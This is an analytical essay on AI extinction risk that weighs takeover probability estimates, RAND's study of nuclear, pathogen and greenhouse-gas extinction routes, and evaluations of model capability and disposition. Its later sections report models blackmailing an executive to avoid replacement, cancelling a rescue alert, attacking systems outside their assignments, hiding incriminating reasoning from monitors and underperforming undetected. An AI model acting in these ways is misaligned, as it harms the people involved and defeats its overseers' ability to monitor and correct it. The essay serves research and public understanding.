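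A small reason to spare us might not be enough if the AI were impatient. An AI that values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month. That is about fifty million times the loss calculated earlier for a perfectly patient AI. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also gain less from a takeover and be readier to make deals with people. The AI might also be racing others, or might never get around to saving us. People and organisations are bad at acting on their smallest priorities, even when doing so takes very little effort.

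Deliberate killing gets the lowest estimate. Training data is full of people, so an AI could develop preferences about us that are worse for us than indifference. Greenblatt thinks it would probably drop such specific preferences on reflection. Christiano adds that an AI might have other goals that conflict with our survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

The probability of extinction from industry depends almost entirely on whether an AI with effectively all power would have a reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would at about 85%. He thinks everyone would die if it had no such reason, so he gives extinction from industry a probability of 15%. A commenter on his notes gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, including for reasons of trade. On that estimate, industry alone would cause extinction with a probability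 of around 85%.

The commenter illustrates how slight concern for people could work by imagining an AI that loses one point for each person it kills, gains ten for each star it lets people use as they like, and gains a thousand for each star it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, as many as it could gain by using eight million stars. It would therefore slow its industry down to spare us, but would never give us a star. The commenter thinks such an AI is very unlikely, because training that came so close to human values would probably have prevented the takeover. An AI with badly distorted human values might instead run crude simulations of people who constantly praise it.

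Commenting on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely if AI took over. He later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20%. His total also depends on his definition of death, which includes rewiring people against their will until they are someone else, but excludes scanning them into a computer with their informed consent. His 25% therefore covers some worlds where human bodies are still alive, and he counts some people without bodies as survivors.

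### Takeover, mass death and a worse future

Christiano's 2023 estimates cover a wider question because they aren't conditional on a takeover. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how they fit together. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AIs that people build, 7% by AIs that those AIs go on to build |
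| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without one, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added. On these figures, most people die in about half of takeovers. There is also a 26% chance (46% minus 20%) that humanity permanently damages its future while most people stay alive, which is higher than the 20% chance that most people die.

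None of the rows gives the probability of extinction. By "most people" Christiano meant more than half, so the 20% includes disasters that leave billions of survivors. He drew these distinctions to clear up confusion about his views, but when he added up the third row, he called the 9% an "extinction probability", although it was his estimate for most people dying. He later admitted that this was imprecise.

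In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without better alignment, and that most people might then die. The transcript of the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto that November, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), begins with his view that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means AI systems running the world in pursuit of their own goals, when even a president couldn't stop them.

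Christiano did not include death in this definition. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, humanity would no longer govern itself. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this passage accurately, but its subtitle attributes a stronger claim to Christiano, that AI "will probably kill most of us".

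Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. That could be true even if the probability of dying that way was well below 50%, since cancer causes only about a quarter of deaths in Canada.

The most alarming press reports quoted Christiano on people being "dead or enslaved". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI misalignment would prevent a person from living normally within a year, either because they were dead or enslaved or because of "collateral damage". The 20% therefore covers everything from death to severe disruption, and is not a forecast of extinction or takeover. Christiano told a podcast that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover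 risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

These estimates were higher than the ones he had given in September, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He attributed the change partly to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Such results are evidence about capability and how soon a takeover might become possible, but they are very weak evidence about whether an AI in control would let people live.

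His estimate for a world that takes no precautions has changed much less. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one, and he later said in Toronto that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip".

### Surviving without control

Some ways of sparing people would take fewer resources than others. Greenblatt estimates that an AI could preserve Earth using less than a billionth of its resources. It could use less by letting its industry boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter, and it might need only about a trillionth to keep them as digital copies. An AI that cared just enough to keep us alive might therefore choose one of the worst lives available for us. It could also let everyone live out a normal lifespan but prevent them from having children, in which case humanity would go extinct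 without a massacre.

People could also lose control without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose that leverage, and their votes and spending matter less. Losses in one area worsen losses in the others, since whoever has the money can buy political influence and shape what people believe. Co-author David Duvenaud discusses the idea in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

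Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe in its own right. To conclude that everyone would die, we would also have to explain why people with no influence would lose the means to stay alive.

Competition for land is one possible explanation. Suppose an economy run by AI doubles every year for ten years while people's total income stays the same. Their share of the economy would fall to about a thousandth of what it was. They could still buy plenty of anything that machines had made cheaper, but there would be no more land than before, and AI-run companies could outbid them for the fields that grow their food. People who owned farmland would be safe as long as the courts protected their property, but they would no longer have any say in whether that continued.

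## Studies of whether extinction is physically feasible

Most estimates of what a victorious AI would do with people assume that it could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined that assumption in their May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

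Vermeer and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then tried to disprove it, as Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Disasters that left survivors didn't count, even if society collapsed. The study was better suited to showing that extinction is possible than to showing that it isn't, because a single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but if they found none, they might have missed something.

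### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The RAND team examined three threats that people often call existential. In the study, "geoengineering" means deliberately heating the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings at length and calls the exercise a wargame, though it was a scenario analysis.

| Threat | RAND's finding | Main obstacle to killing everyone |
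|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction under existing constraints | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team couldn't tell how likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Someone would have to hide an enormous industrial project |

Vermeer's team thought that even using all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably not cause human extinction. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland, and even the worst choice of targets would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. By contrast, a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026 describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life".

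Whether an AI could start a nuclear war is a separate question. According to the Los Angeles Times, the RAND team concluded that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into their decisions about nuclear weapons or an AI gained unauthorised access. Heidy Khlaaf told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive, though this also shows that such a barrier fails once somebody carries a drive inside. Weaker safeguards would make a nuclear war more likely to start, but no more likely to kill the last survivors.

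The team took pandemics more seriously. They thought an attacker could probably achieve a death rate close to 100% and spread the disease around the world quickly, but they couldn't determine how the attacker would reach communities that cut themselves off. In their scenario, people oversaw and carried out the attack with help from AI.

The three researchers thought ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They hesitated because they couldn't see what AI would add, so the clearest way they found to cause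 extinction is one that a determined group of people might use without AI.

Press accounts have made these results sound more comforting than they are. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Vermeer comparing extinction forecasts to prophecies and says his team thinks extinction threats should probably be ruled out. The latter is the columnist's interpretation. The team left one of its three cases open and judged another to be a real threat.

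### What an AI would need

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer calls all four "capabilities", but the first is a disposition and the second depends partly on how much access people grant. He thinks somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

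The RAND team treated the aim of causing extinction as a requirement because each of its scenarios takes sustained, deliberate effort, such as pursuing the survivors of a pandemic or concealing the manufacture of the gases for long enough. This is convincing for the three scenarios, which are all attacks, but it doesn't answer MIRI's argument that an AI's industry might make Earth uninhabitable without the AI intending to kill anyone, as in the waste-heat example. The RAND team didn't study that possibility.

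The requirement to operate without maintainers creates a timing problem, because a pandemic would also kill the people who run power stations and data centres. The researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down. The AI would then stop working while isolated groups of people were still alive.

Soares thinks robots could remove this obstacle. If they could build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots, he told CNN, they would be "a new mechanical life form", and humanity might pass the point of no return without noticing. No such robots exist on any scale, and Elon Musk's Optimus robots have repeatedly been delayed past their announced dates. But the obstacle, like the dependence Richards and colleagues describe, would last only until the automation was finished.

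### The last survivors

With 8.3 billion people alive, a disaster can kill almost everyone and still leave a large population.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999999% | Less than one, on average |

Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. If so, even a disaster that killed 999,999 of every million people might not cause extinction.

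The table is slightly too optimistic, because survivors also need to find each other. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people everywhere, a town of 20,000 would have two survivors, and a city of ten million would have a thousand. Many of the 830,000 survivors would be alone, without the skills to grow food, and some would never find a group to join.

But disasters don't strike evenly, which makes extinction less likely. If one person in a thousand is out of a disaster's reach, 8.3 million people survive, however deadly it is to everyone else. Many of them would already be living in groups, on islands or in remote villages, where people know how to get by with few supplies.

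Given time, people can also increase the number who are out of reach. The review *Extinction of the human species* explains that to cause extinction, an event would have to affect almost everyone in every environment and defeat our ability to learn and respond. Several Pacific island countries kept COVID-19 out for more than a year, and people would presumably try harder against a disease that killed nearly everyone who caught it. Isolation is also dangerous, though, especially on islands that import their fuel and medicine.

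Disaster scenarios tend to cover only briefly the stage that the RAND team found hardest, killing the last survivors. In a scenario on the AI 2027 website, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026), a biological attack kills most of humanity, and the people left in bunkers and submarines "are mopped up by drones".

A nuclear winter could kill billions of people and still fall far short of extinction. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after a nuclear war. They estimated that more than two billion people could die, mostly from hunger, after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

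Even the larger war would leave roughly a billion or more people alive. Most countries would be unable to feed their populations, but in the models Australia still had enough food and New Zealand suffered less than most. If Xia and colleagues were far too optimistic about everywhere else, and nobody outside those two countries survived, the war would kill 99.6% of humanity. About 33 million people would still be alive, some 40 times as many as if 99.99% had died.

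The models calculate how many people the available food could support. They don't predict what would happen next, including whether governments would keep functioning, how many refugees would arrive or whether farmers would have fuel. Problems with any of these could raise the death toll. For everyone to die, though, such problems would have to kill everyone in every surviving community, including those that had hardly depended on trade.

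Vermeer's team acknowledged two weaknesses in this reassuring picture. An attacker might combine several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. A small population without modern technology would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. As a hypothetical example, suppose the survivors have a 5% chance of dying out in each century until they recover. Their total risk is 5% if recovery takes one century, but about 40% if it takes ten. Extinction could therefore come long after the catastrophe that made it more likely.

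### If the AI wins first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, replied to RAND's report a month later in *Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that conquerors seldom begin by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that an AI would likewise take control first, by force or manipulation, and could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan" if it wanted to. A comment defending the reply adds that the AI would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

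This is a good answer to part of RAND's analysis. An AI that already ran the world could take a century to automate the power stations, so that it no longer needed people to maintain them, and several more centuries to search for people in hiding. It wouldn't have to launch a surprise attack with whatever weapons it could steal. Killing eight billion people who can still fight back would be difficult, but that is weak evidence about what could happen to them after they had lost.

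Another commenter complained that the reply changes the question, since the RAND team had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction. The complaint is partly right, because the reply makes the killing easier by assuming that the AI has already won. How likely the AI is to win is a separate question, and the bombing of one town, Rotterdam, is weak evidence about it, especially since the bombing came at the end of a five-day invasion by a large army.

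The comparison with the Netherlands is also weak because the Dutch surrendered expecting most people to survive. People who expected to die either way would have much less reason to stop fighting, so an AI planning extinction would have to hide its intentions until resistance was hopeless. Surrender also doesn't reveal where everyone is, and hundreds of thousands of people in the Netherlands went into hiding during the occupation.

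The "no hurry" claim also assumes that control would last. The German occupation ended after five years because armies arrived from outside. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, at least on Earth, but it might split into factions or lose a war with a rival AI.

Unlimited time makes extinction easier to carry out but doesn't give the AI a reason to do it, so the condition "if desired" still has to be met. Over billions of years, even a rare change of mind could become likely. If an AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to kill everyone in each century, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100,000 years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from century to century. An AI that protected its goals from change, as Bostrom expects, might settle its attitude to people early and never revisit it, in which case more time would make little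 difference.

More broadly, the Observatory objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases. To predict that it would use one of these, Vermeer's team had to guess the plans of something much smarter than they are.

### Does anyone have to say how?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks we should expect to miss some of the ways AI could cause human extinction. He told the news agency AFP, as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that chimpanzees probably couldn't list every way in which humans might exterminate them. He named a few possibilities, including new pathogens, a nuclear war started by deception, and removing oxygen from the atmosphere. He stressed that such fears don't concern current systems.

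Russell is right that a method of causing extinction may exist even if we can't imagine it, and the comparison with chimpanzees supports this. But it also shows that having a method isn't enough. Humans have long had the means to kill every chimpanzee and haven't done it, although chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests.

Unknown methods are also limited by physics, as one of Russell's examples, the loss of atmospheric oxygen, shows. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up about a thousandth of it. To bind half of it in rust, an AI would need about 700,000 years' worth of steel at the world's present rate of production. The air at sea level would then contain about as much oxygen as the air at 5,500 metres, which is slightly higher than the highest town today.

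An industry that kept doubling could reach that scale after about 20 doublings, so physics doesn't rule it out. By then, however, the AI's industry would be far larger than all of humanity's, and people would have failed to stop it from growing. An AI could remove the oxygen after taking over the world, but that does little to explain how it would take over.

Soares considers such details beside the point. He told CNN that he worries about an AI "that can start from almost nothing" and end up with nuclear weapons of its own or something more advanced. People often defend this view by comparing the AI to a chess master. But we are confident in a chess master because we have thousands of recorded games between players of different strengths, as well as knowing that the player wants to win. We also assume that both sides start with the same pieces, since a grandmaster who gave up the queen might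 well lose to a good amateur. We have no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and we don't know how large a disadvantage the AI would start with.

Khlaaf objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she says, they resemble religious arguments. A forecast that AI will kill everyone within ten years is falsifiable in a narrow sense, because it will be wrong if anyone is still alive after ten years. But people need to decide what to do before then, and if the forecast is right, nobody will be left to confirm it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that setting a deadline and waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction of extinction. He suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which people can observe.

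A claim that an AI would find some way to kill everyone, whatever obstacles we point out, is much harder to test. If RAND's researchers show that nuclear weapons wouldn't kill everyone, Soares can answer that the AI would use something else. He may be right, but no study of any particular weapon could count against that answer. Khlaaf's standard gives us a reason not to treat Soares's confidence as a scientific result, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, since an untestable claim can still be true.

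People who expect extinction could answer much of this objection without predicting which method an AI would use. They could say what any method would have to achieve, such as reaching isolated communities and keeping machines running after their operators had died, and explain why an AI would be able to do it. Researchers can measure some of those abilities long before an AI has all of them.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, wants this kind of physical evidence before governments base laws on a threat. He told CNN that making a dangerous virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, because one piece out of place can make the whole thing collapse. If biological design usually worked, he says, "drug design would be very easy". He also credits laws and supply controls with preventing the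 spread of chemical weapons, even though blueprints are available online.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks an AI could get around the practical difficulties by tricking a person into doing the work. Many researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Tricking someone might give an AI access to a laboratory, but it wouldn't make the experiments succeed more often.

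Failure matters less to someone who can keep trying. Drug companies, for example, fail most of the time but still produce drugs. If each attempt at a project has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the project down, the chance of succeeding before that happens is about one in six. Whether Xing's point is reassuring therefore depends on how often attempts fail and how likely someone is to notice them. Both could change as laboratories become more automated.

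## Tests of AI models: what they can do and what they aim at

Researchers now test AI models for dangerous abilities and for the disposition to use them. Tests of today's models can't settle what a superintelligence would do, but they provide evidence about two assumptions behind the inference: that a system good at most things will be good at dangerous things, and that it will tend to have destructive aims.

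### Does one ability explain the scores?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of every score. If AI models have a strong general factor, a model that scores higher than other models on law and algebra will probably score higher on hacking too.

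Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and health. The published version uses data from March 2024. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac warn that their figure may be somewhat inflated because their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than the best tests of people.

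Even with a correlation of 0.73, models' scores on one test leave nearly half of the variation in their scores on another unexplained. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, and 0.73² is about 0.53.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a somewhat weaker general factor in a newer set of tests. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much fainter pattern separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models do well at operating software and completing office tasks, but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics.

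Part of the general factor may just reflect the passage of time. Newer AI models are better than old ones at almost everything, so scores on different tests rise together, much as children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, and warned that comparing models released years apart raises such figures. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

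Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models from one period at a time. On four tests, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. This might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to confirm it. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three, whereas Ilić found one.

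Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would get similar test scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for each one because customers want them all. Dangerous skills would emerge without anyone training for them in the deep world, but in the contingent world only if somebody trained them or something very similar. Companies do pay for programming and planning, which are useful to an attacker, but hardly anyone is paying for skill at finding the last survivors of a pandemic.

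Epoch's author leans slightly towards the contingent view because of the Claude pattern, but calls the pattern weak evidence. A general factor also doesn't show how high the abilities are, since psychologists have found one in dogs and deer.

### Hacking has improved faster than biology

The clearest evidence that general-purpose models acquire dangerous skills comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that it completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that this version was also the first to complete the institute's other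 simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later did better on The Last Ones than Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

A small gain in reliability per step can make a big difference on a 32-step task. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, an AI would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 3 times in 10 (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3), and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10. At 98.4% per step, it would complete a 1,000-step plan only about once in nine million attempts. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so they would do better than this on long plans, but people would also be working against a plan to take over the world.

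In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a cyber rating of Critical, the highest in its safety framework and a first for one of its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in outside tests the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

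Astra didn't make a similar leap in biology, where OpenAI rates it High, one level below Critical. OpenAI rates it below High for improving AI systems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three prediction tasks among its biology tests. The last column shows the score at which OpenAI would start to suspect a Critical ability.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
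|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Irregular) | 15% | 38% | None given |
| Which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Refusals don't explain the low scores on the last two tests, because a version of Astra without the usual refusals scored 0.35 and 0.45. The thresholds are rough. OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 experts and calls them preliminary.

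Astra is much better at answering written questions about laboratory work. On a test of virology troubleshooting, it scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22% and an expert at the 80th percentile scored about 31%. But on another test, about fixing errors in common laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% of a similarly strong expert.

It is also unclear how much good written answers help someone doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks were in dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

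Those percentages amount to about four people versus five. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI either doubling or halving a novice's chances. The trial used models from mid-2025, so we can't tell from it how much Astra would help. But it is a reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that someone could make a pathogen.

### Narrow training, broad hostility

Several experiments test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The most surprising is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention humanity, power or violence. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

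After retraining on insecure code, GPT-4o gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and sometimes produced statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

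The retraining left GPT-4o with much the same knowledge but made some of its stated aims far worse, which is good evidence that a real system's disposition can change while its ability stays about the same. It also shows that training can produce a disposition nobody chose. But the researchers produced this one by training the model on examples of bad behaviour, and the original model, which was just as capable, didn't have it. This counts against the idea that ability alone makes a model hostile.

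*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would later draw bad answers, so the outcome depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the new examples. Saying that humans should be slaves is much easier than enslaving them, so these results don't show how a retrained model would act if it had real power.

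### Blackmail and a trapped executive

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how 16 models from several developers acted when given the job of managing email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

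In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic had deliberately made the scenario extremely contrived and removed most of the options a real employee would have. It said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, but not with the aim of killing anyone.

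Anthropic's report attributes these actions to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how humanlike descriptions affect what people think of AI, later used the report's text as material. Readers can accept the blackmail rates without deciding whether "deliberate" is the right word, and the answer makes little difference to the person being blackmailed.

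The scenario supports one part of the case for instrumental convergence, because the models acted to avoid replacement without being told to value their own survival. It gives less support to the idea that a model would do this whatever its goal, since the scenario included a threat and an obvious way to remove it. Letting one man die to avoid replacement is appalling, but it differs from causing extinction, because a model might do it and still not be inclined to harm anyone who wasn't in its way.

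A newer test suggests that this kind of behaviour doesn't have to increase with ability. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built what it calls honeypots, which are very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking systems outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious misbehaviour warnings for Astra as for Sol.

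OpenAI had trained Astra to stay within its assignments, so this shows that training can change a model's disposition while its ability grows. It doesn't show that Astra is safe, because these are a company's tests of its own product, and Astra could do badly in situations its developers didn't think of. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability. It also found that Astra has more control than Sol over the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform without being detected when testers instructed it to.

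### Nuclear crises on paper

Simulated crises come closest to testing whether a model would choose mass death. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), AI agents ran imaginary countries. Every model tested escalated to some degree, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and nuclear strikes were rare but did occur. Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in 2025. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), they found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive people without being told to, and that better reasoning often made this more likely.

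In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer.

The wording of the scenarios probably contributed. In one, the model reads that its opponent plans to overthrow the government, that defeat means prison or execution for its leaders, and that time is running out. The text mentions the taboo on nuclear weapons, then adds that "all options must be considered". A model that then uses a nuclear weapon may be acting out the role the scenario assigned it.

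*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) produced very different results. It tested eight leading models on scenarios that experts had written about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models almost never used nuclear weapons, though they threatened to far more often. Their answers changed from run to run, and the most aggressive models were among the least consistent. The country a model represented affected its choices more than sentences urging it to strike did.

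The two results are compatible, because one came from a long game against an escalating rival and the other from a single decision. Together they show that a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the situation, so it is hard to attribute to a fixed aim. Even a model that launched every time would be weak evidence that AI would cause human extinction, because RAND concluded that detonating all the world's warheads would probably leave survivors. A leader who uses a nuclear weapon to save a country also wants at least some people to live.

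### The Hot Mess study

If a model's choices vary this much, its failures may not serve any consistent goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that people who fear a paperclip-making superintelligence assume it would be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it did would serve one goal. He noted that humans, the smartest animals on Earth, constantly undermine their own plans. He called this being a "hot mess" and suggested that smarter systems might be less coherent.

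Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the idea into something they could measure. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from each other. The researchers call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

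error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a delivery robot is meant to stop at your door. If it always stops three metres to the left, its bias is 3, its variance is 0, and its error is 9. Its error-incoherence is 0 because every mistake is the same. If it stops three metres to the left half the time and three metres to the right the other half, its average position is at the door, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The error is still 9, but the error-incoherence is 1. If it stops one metre to the left half the time and five metres to the left the other half, its bias is 3 and its variance is 4. Its error is then 9 + 4 = 13, and its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

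A robot with a secret preference for your neighbour's house would always stop to the left, while a merely unreliable one would stop on either side. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied a similar formula to the probabilities a model gave each answer.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Their firmest finding is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency.

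Longer tasks are usually harder, which might explain this. So the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with attempts that used less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but errors were less consistent in the longer attempts.

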